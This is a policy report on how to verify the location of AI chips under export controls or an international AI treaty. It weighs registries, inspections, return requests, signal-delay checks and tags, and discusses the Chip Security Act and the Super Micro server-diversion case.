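Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end of that range would be difficult to hide, because Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a site with 100,000 would need 150 to 200 megawatts. They judged that a state would be less likely to put such a site on the seabed than underground or in a disguised site on land. The main obstacle to a seabed site is repairs, since technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule underwater.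 When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days.

A count and a physical search can make up for each other's weaknesses. A count with a 1 percent error could miss 20 clusters of 10,000 chips each, but satellites have a fair chance of finding clusters that large. Satellites can't find a cluster of 500 chips, but a serial-number list can show that 500 particular chips are missing and who bought them.

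### Following chips instead of looking for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both methods but puts more weight on tracking chips, for three reasons.

A state with enough chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000. Each group would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A training run split across 20 such sites would have 100,000 chips. Splitting the run might raise its cost by, say, 30 percent, which a government that wanted to cheat could afford.

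Second, most data centres are not used for AI. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report cites an estimate that other work accounted for more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity use. That share has surely fallen since, but a rule covering every large data centre would still require inspections of many buildings that contain no accelerators. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, and their owners would refuse to let inspectors in.

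The third reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. It is much easier to station inspectors at 20 known factories than to search a continent for an unknown number of buildings.

The argument is strong for chips that don't exist yet. If inspectors record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site, the number of hidden chips can't grow, so inspectors have to search for them only once. But the same report acknowledges that millions of chips have already been sold and that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

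### Old sales, resale and other factories

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which then sell the servers to others, so Nvidia's records may end one or two steps before the owner. About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown, including dozens of small cloud companies and government-sponsored projects.

The oldest chips probably have the worst records. Epoch AI's table adds up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold before 2024, only 8 percent of the 20.2 million total. But if inspectors failed to find a tenth of these, 160,000 would be missing, enough for 10,000 clusters of 16.

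Resale can also put an innocent owner's chips on the missing list. Suppose a university sold 64 accelerators to a dealer that has since closed. The chips may now belong to a film studio that has never heard of the treaty. An amnesty, or a payment for registering old chips, would give such an owner a reason to come forward.

Some chips also come from companies outside the supply chain that inspectors could most easily monitor. The Chinese company Huawei doesn't publish its output of AI chips, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates. Its table lists 1.25 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, worth about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and warns against taking the confidence intervals too literally. If the true figure were 20 percent higher, the gap between estimated production and known chips would leave out 140,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need access to the factories that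 make Huawei's chips to correct the production figure.

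## Ways to check where a genuine chip is

A registry lists the chips that should exist, but to find out where they are, somebody has to follow their paperwork, visit them, have them sent in, or time their replies to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald compared such methods for use by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. They chose methods that could be in place within about a year and suggest that these could also help monitor an international agreement on AI.

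They rated each method against three kinds of opponent: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgement and don't come from trials.

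| Method | Rating | What a good result shows | What a missing answer could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | The papers agree about where the chip went | Diversion or bad filing |
| Video inspection | Medium | The chip appeared to be in the room | Diversion or a broken camera |
| On-site inspection | High | The chip was in the room that day | Diversion, a repair or an unreported move |
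| Random return request | High | The owner could produce the chip at short notice | Diversion, a lost parcel or a late courier |
| Signal delay | High | The chip was within a certain distance of a known server | Diversion, a network fault, or a chip that is switched off or in a crate |

### Following the paperwork

In a document check, an auditor picks exported chips at random and compares the papers for each one. She first checks the export licence against the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement about who will use the chip. She then checks these against the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. If the invoice lists 27 servers for Kuala Lumpur and the warehouse logged 20, she asks about the other seven.

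The check works best on the first sale, before the chips reach the many small resellers. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is also liable, but an American auditor usually can't make it show its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see the check mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to forbidden customers.

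Documents that agree with each other are weak evidence of where a chip is, since the defendants in the Earthmade and Taiwan cases allegedly supplied false ones. A missing document is also weak evidence, because honest firms lose documents and a careful smuggler's records may well be more complete than theirs.

### Visiting the chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends in its list of serial numbers, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list. They should also confirm that the equipment works, because one group of alleged smugglers showed inspectors replicas. For stronger proof of a chip's identity, they can give it a test while it is running that it can pass only with its secret key.

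BIS can tell from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it should have now. If a Malaysian company received 4,000 chips and lawfully resold 500, an inspector who counts 3,500 can't tell from the filings whether the other 500 were lawfully resold or smuggled. BIS already requires one group of specially approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend that requirement to others.

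An inspector without a proper list of serial numbers can still notice that something is badly wrong. If a company has bought about 10,000 chips and its only data centre has room for 500, she should investigate.

Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video is cheaper. The auditor can watch through fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen, or can tell an employee carrying a camera through the building where to go, which rack to open, or what code to hold up. The researchers rate video lower than a visit partly because AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time.

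### Asking for the chip back

Inspectors can also stay where they are and have the chip come to them. A random return request would work as follows:

1. BIS draws serial numbers at random from a central registry of chips and their owners.
2. It tells each owner to send the chosen chip to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours.
3. Trained staff check the chip's identity and look for swapped labels.
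4. BIS returns the chip. It could lend the owner a spare in the meantime.

If the chip arrives late or not at all, BIS investigates or sends an inspector. The deadline is short so that an owner has little time to fetch a chip from abroad. But a parcel can cross a border in two days, so Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier company, whose records should show where it collected the parcel.

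The burden on honest owners would be modest. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults, so data centres already know how to replace chips. The embassies would need more preparation, since they would have to have secure storage and staff who can recognise a counterfeit accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

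BIS would need surprisingly few requests to discover a large loss. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and BIS makes *n* random requests, then:

P(at least one request hits a missing chip) = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each request has a 99 percent chance of being for a chip that is still there. The chance that all 300 requests are for chips that are still there is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the chance that at least one is for a missing chip is about 95 percent.

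| Share of registered chips missing | Chance that 300 requests hit one | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of requests BIS needs depends heavily on how it spreads them and hardly at all on the size of the registry, as long as the registry is much larger than the sample. If 1,000 chips (0.01 percent) are missing from a world registry of 10 million, BIS would need about 30,000 requests. If it suspects that all 1,000 disappeared from one country with 100,000 registered chips, it can make 300 requests there and have the same chance of success.

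A few random checks are enough to test a single suspicious buyer. The Taiwanese dealer's 130 servers would have held 1,040 accelerators, of which 592 allegedly went to China. A request to check four accelerators chosen at random would then have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one that was missing.

A failed request doesn't prove diversion. Suppose 2 percent of honest owners miss the deadline because of a holiday or a lost parcel. If 1 percent of the chips in a country are missing, 300 requests there would produce about three failures from diversion and six from honest owners, and BIS would have to follow up all nine.

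The formula covers only registered chips, because BIS has to name a serial number to make a request. The probability that BIS finds an unregistered chip this way is zero, however many requests it makes.

### Timing a signal

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The check is a timed version of attestation. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. The greatest distance the signal could have covered is then:

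maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Every kilometre between the server and the chip therefore adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip.

Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore, and its reply takes 5 milliseconds. At the speed of signals in fibre, 200,000 kilometres per second, the chip can be at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2, or 500 kilometres, from the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

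A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, which can clear a chip. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Hainan. The delay might also come from a busy network or an indirect cable route, so it doesn't show that the chip has left the country. The landmark servers therefore have to be close to the data centres they check.

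Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in 2025, explains that satellite navigation wouldn't work instead because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and too easy to fake. It also reports an estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the range Avellar and Grunewald cite. They also cite a cost of less than $1 million to develop the chips' new firmware. Each year, the network would cost about as much as three to thirteen B300 servers do in China.

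Location verification has become a key proposal for enforcing export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Rajaraman and colleagues write that CSET judged location verification and physical inspection the most feasible combination.

Someone who controls the network around a chip, or one of the landmark servers, may be able to distort the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this but still rate the method "high". That rating seems fair against a broker in Kuala Lumpur but too generous against a government that owns both the data centre and the cables.

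The other weakness is that a chip can't reply until somebody has installed it and connected it to a network, so this method can't check its location during shipping or storage. The servers in the Taiwan case allegedly left for China without being installed where the dealer said they would be. Landmark servers would have received no replies from them, but the same would be true of an honest customer's servers waiting for electricity. Return requests can partly fill this gap, since an owner can send back a chip that is still in its crate.

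### A radio inside the package

A reply over the internet passes through the owner's server and network, which add variable delays. The verifier has to set a time limit that allows for slow but honest replies. A chip in the wrong country may also reply within that limit, and each millisecond added to the limit allows the chip to be another 100 kilometres away.

In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed avoiding the owner's equipment altogether. The maker would put a 5G radio in the same package as the accelerator, and a licensed phone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. The chip would answer the verifier's challenges by radio, and the verifier would check with the phone company that the chip was connected to that cell.

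They estimate how far away a chip could be without its replies arriving too late:

undetected distance = speed in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

The simulation covered 20 versions of a cell, with 1,000 checks in each. On ordinary 5G, the fastest honest reply took about 17 milliseconds and the time limit had to be about 56, so a chip could be about 3,900 kilometres farther away than claimed without being detected. That margin is too large to tell Malaysia from China. On a version of 5G designed for short delays, the fastest honest reply took 3.1 milliseconds and the limit was 5.7, which reduced the distance to 260 kilometres.

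The design also prevents an owner from keeping a chip running by ignoring the checks. Each successful check gives the chip a lease, which lets it compute for a short time. If the next check fails or never comes, the chip stops when the lease runs out and resumes after the next successful check. An earlier design by other researchers destroyed the chip's key after one failure. In the simulation, that rule would have permanently disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, because the time limit rejects about one honest reply in a thousand.

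The only evidence so far is a simulation of one chip per cell with no other traffic, and the simulation left out the check with the phone company. In a real data centre, thousands of chips would share the cell. The proposal also wouldn't work for the millions of accelerators already sold without a radio in the package.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exporters to use methods like these. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill.

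Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that the department adds. It can take four forms:

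- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements, from an American company or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks with a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department may choose different forms for different regions and companies. It cannot use the Act to require a kill switch, a device that disables the chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The 5G design involves all of these in some form, so the Act couldn't make it compulsory. The department may also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they would burden American competitiveness too much.

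By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last needed for three bills and that the text of the whole package was expected within days. The final wording could still differ from Huizenga's.

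### Objections from the industry and from supporters

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, disputes this and told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

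Foster's account isn't sufficient evidence on its own because he wants the Act to pass, but the H100 prototype supports it. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, also supports it. He told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. The association is right that nobody has tested the system on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it, which is a good reason to combine it with inspections, as the Act allows.

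Industry groups have also complained about cost. In July 2025, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. The revised text requires the department to study costs and feasibility and to consult companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, costing a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate leaves out what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, so it doesn't answer the industry's complaint.

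Companies also fear losing foreign customers, who might see a chip that reports to an American server as a spying device and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters reply that a signal-delay check reveals neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing, but customers may not find that reassuring even if it is true. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected to the plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill.

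Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but makes several points that the Act's text supports. The Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. The one-year deadline was originally 180 days. The Act allows but doesn't require the department to record each exported chip's location and user.

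The most serious of these problems is that the record is optional. Without the record, BIS would have no list to draw serial numbers from, and an inspector would still not know how many chips to expect.

The June text is also weaker on reporting than the March text that Rehman quotes. The March text required the department's final rule to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, whereas the June text says the rule "may include" such a duty. If the department leaves it out, a chip in Kuala Lumpur could stop responding and its exporter would not necessarily have to tell anyone.

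The Act also can't impose requirements on chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys through an American company, as the Florida group allegedly did, could get a chip without a security mechanism, unless the maker puts one in every chip it sells.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. The company was more definite a year later, when Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

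The software was designed to be optional for customers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the data centre operator installs the program that sends the reports, and so can also remove it. A smuggler's customer has a reason to do that, unlike a company that wants to keep track of its own chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neo-cloud" companies, which rent out computing power, would have to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the people using its chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) describes the change as mandatory tracking of certain foreign clients' chips.

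A tool that locates users can reveal that someone in Shanghai is renting a chip in Singapore, but it would also have to locate the chip to reveal that someone has moved the chip to Shanghai.

### From a list of numbers to evidence of place

A registry entry that places a chip in Kuala Lumpur only records what someone reported. Documents add more statements, often from the same people. Inspections, return requests and signal-delay measurements can provide physical evidence of where a chip is, because the owner has to produce the chip or the chip has to respond within a time limit. All three also require authentication, so that the examiner knows she has the right chip.

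These methods also work well together. Signal delay can check every connected chip daily at little cost. Return requests can cover chips in storage, and inspectors can visit owners whose chips don't respond or don't arrive. But a missing reply is informative only if the chip is registered, because nobody expects a reply from an unregistered chip.

Of the three methods, only an inspection can find an unregistered chip directly, and only if the inspector enters the right room and sees a serial number that isn't on her list. Otherwise, the registry has to be complete, which means checking it against the makers' production records and tracking down old sales.

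Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, and its government has hidden 5,000 more that it bought before the registry existed. BIS makes 300 random requests, and all 300 chips arrive on time. BIS can then be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 of the registered chips are missing, but it has learned nothing about the 5,000 hidden ones.

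## Where authentication still matters: replicas, false destruction and tags

An inspector can normally notice that a diverted chip is missing, but its owner can put a replica in its place. The argument that anti-counterfeiting measures largely miss hidden genuine chips is weakest in this case, because the replica is a counterfeit that an authenticity test can expose.

In the earlier example, makers have produced 1,000 chips, inspectors have watched 50 being shredded and counted 930 in declared data centres, and 20 are missing. The owner of the missing chips could put 20 dummies in his racks, which would raise the inspectors' count to 950. Or he could hand in 20 dummies for shredding, which would raise the number recorded as destroyed to 70. Either way, the recorded total would come to 1,000, and nobody would be looking for the 20 working chips he still has.

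### A warehouse full of dummies

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with using dummies to hide the diversion of AI servers to China. Prosecutors didn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the three were associated with the company. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang worked in sales in Taiwan, and Willy Sun was a contractor described in the indictment as a "fixer".

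The alleged scheme appears in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. It worked as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for the company's own use.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
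3. Super Micro shipped the servers to its site in Taiwan and then to the buyer.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
5. The defendants staged thousands of dummies, which were non-working physical replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real servers.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but that total is not a measure of how much was diverted. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $281,000 each, the average price in the Earthmade transaction, $510 million would be about 1,800 servers.

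When Super Micro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, the dummies were already in a rented warehouse. Some were allegedly reused for a separate inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker unpacking them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting them back in Super Micro boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this episode to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly lied to the Commerce officer. One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment.

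Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and his trial is due in March 2027. Sun's plea is good evidence of a scheme, but the claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

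Super Micro is not a defendant. An inquiry led by its board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). An earlier inquiry in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already running, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. Those transactions may have involved other buyers, but reviewing transactions is a weak way to find out whether a box in a warehouse contains a server.

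### Which test would have exposed them

The hair dryer was useful because auditors often identify a server by its sticker. A better test must examine something the smuggler can't peel off. The table compares five tests on three kinds of fake. Prosecutors describe only the non-working replica, but a smuggler who expected better tests could prepare the other two.

| Test | Non-working replica | Cheap working server with a false label | Replica that forwards messages to the real server |
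|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the serial numbers | Passes if the sticker looks right | Passes if the sticker looks right | Passes if the sticker looks right |
| Switch the server on | Fails | Passes | Passes if it looks like a running server |
| Send a cryptographic challenge over the owner's network | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Disconnect the server and send the challenge through the inspector's own cable | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless it has a hidden radio |

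Switching on a single dummy would therefore have been enough. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking the labels for signs of tampering.

Forwarding is an old problem in arms control. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, call it spoofing, where the inspector queries a fake tag and a valid tag elsewhere supplies the answer. For tags read from a distance, they generally recommend including coded time and location information in the response. The problem is easier for an inspector beside a server, who can cut its outside connections and also time the reply. If the real server is 2,000 kilometres away, forwarding the challenge over optical fibre and returning the answer adds about 20 milliseconds.

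She needs to test only a sample of the servers. If 100 of the 1,000 servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing 30 at random gives her a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If all 1,000 are dummies, testing one is enough. Testing crated servers is still inconvenient, because somebody has to unpack them and supply enough electricity to run them.

A failed test would have shown the auditors that the servers were missing, but not where they were. By August 2025, the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly been on their way to China for at least three months. The auditors could have stopped further sales and questioned the buyer, and investigators could have followed the logistics company's records. Investigators would also have had a much stronger case than if the warehouse had been empty, because a buyer might lawfully move its stock, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason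 to fill a warehouse with labelled replicas.

An inspector who could examine only the warehouse therefore needed authentication to detect this diversion. Authentication would not have helped a customs officer who opened one of the unmarked boxes on its way to China, because the server inside was genuine.

### Destroying the wrong chip

False destruction is attractive to a violator because a dummy chip sent to the shredder has to fool only one inspector before the evidence is destroyed, while a dummy in a rack has to fool every inspector who visits. This is particularly true under rules like those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which remove a chip from the register once the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction.

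Even a small rate of fraud could remove hundreds of working chips from the register each year. Suppose a treaty covers 10 million chips and owners retire 0.45 percent of them each year, the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier. That comes to 45,000 chips a year. If 2 percent of the chips destroyed were replicas, 900 genuine chips would leave the register every year while still working.

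Inspectors therefore have to authenticate each chip before it is destroyed and then make sure that nobody swaps it:

1. The inspector sends the running chip a challenge and checks its identity against the register.
2. She keeps it in view, or locks it in a container with a seal that shows any tampering.
3. She checks the seal and watches the chip go into the shredder.
4. The registry marks its number as destroyed, so that any later reply from that chip raises an alarm.

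The last step is like deactivating a medicine pack at the pharmacy. It stops the owner from putting a chip back into a declared data centre after pretending to destroy it. But it has no effect on a chip in a secret building, where nobody checks the number.

Failed chips are harder to authenticate because they can't answer a challenge, and failure is a common reason for owners to hand chips in. A violator could buy a dead chip of the same model as scrap, give it the serial number of one of his working chips and hand it in. The inspector would see a real accelerator that didn't respond, as she would expect of a failed chip.

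She would need an identifying feature that doesn't depend on electricity. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) describes one that Sandia National Laboratories developed for weapons. Technicians cover a serial number with glitter paint, then photograph it under light from several angles. The flakes reflect the light in a pattern that nobody can reproduce. A maker could do something similar to a chip's package, but it would have to record the pattern while the chip was new. For older chips, a laboratory could open the package and examine the silicon. This would identify the model but might not identify the individual unit.

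### How nuclear inspectors deal with substitutes

Nuclear inspectors plan for the possibility that a state will remove fuel and leave dummies in its place, so they count the items and also measure a random sample. They use quick tests to find items that are entirely fake and more precise ones to find items missing only some of their material.

Used reactor fuel in a storage pool, for example, gives off a faint blue and ultraviolet glow called Cherenkov light, which inspectors view from above through a special camera. A steel dummy produces no such light, although radiation from neighboring fuel can make the water around it glow a little. A state might also replace only half the rods in a fuel assembly, so inspectors also check the brightness and pattern of the light.

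Remeasuring every item on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal some items after measuring them. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has random marks on its inner surface. Technicians photograph these marks before an inspector uses the seal and compare them with the photograph when the seal comes back. Without this authentication, the state could break the seal and fit a copy.

Inspectors also use cameras in tamper-proof housings. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that adds laser scanners to create an invisible boundary around the guarded items, so someone who fed the cameras a false picture would still have to spoof the scanners. A treaty could use the same equipment to guard stored chips until they are shredded.

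These methods suit chips well in one respect, because a working chip can prove exactly which chip it is, whereas radiation from a fuel assembly shows only that it contains roughly the right material. But like the chip tests, these methods work only on items that the state presents to inspectors.

In the early 1990s, American and Russian leaders announced that they would dismantle many of their short-range nuclear warheads. Fetter points out in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that neither side could confirm that the other had done so. A warhead is harder to authenticate than a chip because its owner doesn't want a foreign inspector to learn how it works.

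Substitution can also happen during repairs. Fetter and Garwin warn that a country could return fake weapons to a monitored factory and take out real ones in exchange. Similarly, a chip owner could return a replica under warranty and receive a working replacement. The maker would normally notice that it had received an empty shell, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

### Turning a limit into a ban

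Tags give authentication a larger role. Fetter and Garwin made this argument shortly after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. A complete ban is fairly easy to check, because anyone who sees one banned missile has proof of a violation. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, seeing one doesn't prove a violation, because it may be one of those permitted.

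Their solution is to make exactly 100 tags and attach one to each permitted missile. The treaty then bans untagged missiles, so finding one anywhere proves a violation. The inspector doesn't need to know how many missiles exist or where the others are.

Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 accelerator chips and it secretly has 110, spread over several data centres. An inspector who visits one building and counts 22 can't tell whether there are 78 or 88 elsewhere. She could visit the others later, but the owner could move chips between visits. If the 100 permitted chips have tags, she can test chips at random. If the ten extra chips are mixed in with the tagged ones, one test has a 9 percent chance of finding an untagged chip, ten tests have 63 percent, and thirty have 96 percent.

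Tagging works only if the tags cannot be copied, as Fetter and Garwin show with a larger example. Suppose a treaty allows 20,000 tanks at 50 sites, and a country adds 10 percent more. Each site then has 400 legal tanks and 40 illegal ones, and inspectors check 10 percent of the tanks at each site they visit.

| Type of tag | What reveals the violation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A painted number, which the country copies onto the extra tanks | Two tanks with the same number | 1.4% from visiting two sites, or about 50% after a year of weekly visits to two sites |
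| A unique tag that nobody can copy | One tank without a valid tag | 98% from visiting one site |

With painted numbers, every tank looks legal on its own, so inspectors have to find both tanks of a matching pair. Unique tags make each illegal tank evidence by itself. In this example, better authentication raises the chance of detection far more than extra visits could, but it makes no difference for diverted chips that nobody has altered.

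### What a tag for chips would need

A tag must also be impossible to move to another item without leaving evidence. Fetter and Garwin explain that a tag on a tank's fender would be useless because soldiers could unbolt the fender and use it to get one tank after another past the inspectors. Fetter and Garwin would put the tag on the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. The serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case had the same weakness as the fender tag, because they could be moved to other items. A secret key in the accelerator's own silicon is much closer to a tag on the turret.

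A valid key shows that a chip is genuine but not that the treaty permits it, because a maker puts keys into all its chips, including any that a government later hides. The inspector therefore also has to look the chip up in the register of permitted chips. For this purpose, an "untagged" chip is one that isn't on the register, even if tests show that Nvidia made it.

The treaty must also define which chips need a tag. Fetter and Garwin imagine an inspector, under a treaty that limits soldiers, who meets an armed man in uniform without a tag. The government can reply that he is a policeman. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow a similar excuse, because an unregistered chip might belong to a small, lawful cluster. Finding one unregistered chip would prove a violation only if every owner had to register every chip.

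False alarms are another weakness. If one registered chip in a hundred fails to answer because of ordinary faults, inspectors will get used to silent chips. Fetter and Garwin add that a country could deliberately cause more false alarms before cheating, so that the real violation would attract less attention.

States may object that a register of tags reveals to a foreign power where all their chips are. One solution, from the tank example, is to give the full list to a neutral judge who answers only questions such as whether tank 1197 is allowed in zone 11. Cryptography can replace the judge, letting an inspector check that each chip she finds is in its permitted building without learning what is in any other building. This check would detect diversion directly, because even a genuine, registered chip would fail it if the chip were in the wrong place.

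### Some chance of a sighting

Tags can't find a hidden stockpile, as Fetter and Garwin state plainly. They offer an example with 100 untagged missiles scattered over a large area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of spotting any missile there. With four inspections a year, they have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one within two years:

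P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^(100 missiles × 8 inspections) ≈ 80%

The calculation treats each missile as a separate chance of discovery. Armies have a reason to scatter mobile missiles, since an enemy could destroy them all if they were kept together. But chips for a training run need fast connections, so a violator would prefer to keep them in one room. Inspectors would then have one hiding place to find instead of 100, and the chance of discovery in eight inspections would fall to about 1.6 percent, however many chips the room contained.

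Hiding weapons involves difficulties that hiding chips largely avoids. An army can't send untagged missiles to a monitored repair depot or test range, so it would have to build secret ones and employ more people who know about the violation. Satellites can also detect missile tests. A hidden data centre needs electricity, technicians and spare parts, but its engineers can practise openly on declared chips of the same model.

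Fetter and Garwin were also reassured by the view that a secret stockpile matters militarily only if it is a sizable fraction of the permitted one. But for AI chips, 1,000 hidden H100s could be enough for a banned training run even if the country had declared a million.

A violator can also refuse to let inspectors into the building. Fetter and Garwin think a government would invent excuses for a delay before it would let anyone find an untagged missile. They see this as a paradox, because once a treaty has tags, other countries might accept only a missing tag as proof, although inspectors are unlikely ever to see one. They expect tags to work mainly by deterring violations and by forcing a cheater into suspicious behaviour, such as blocking an inspection. For that to help, a treaty has to specify the consequences of blocking one.

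### Serial numbers on missiles

The two main treaties on long-range nuclear weapons used a simpler version of the idea. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required a unique identifier on each intercontinental missile designed for a mobile launcher, the type hardest to count from space. New START, which was in force from 2011 until February 2026, extended identifiers to all the intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers it covered.

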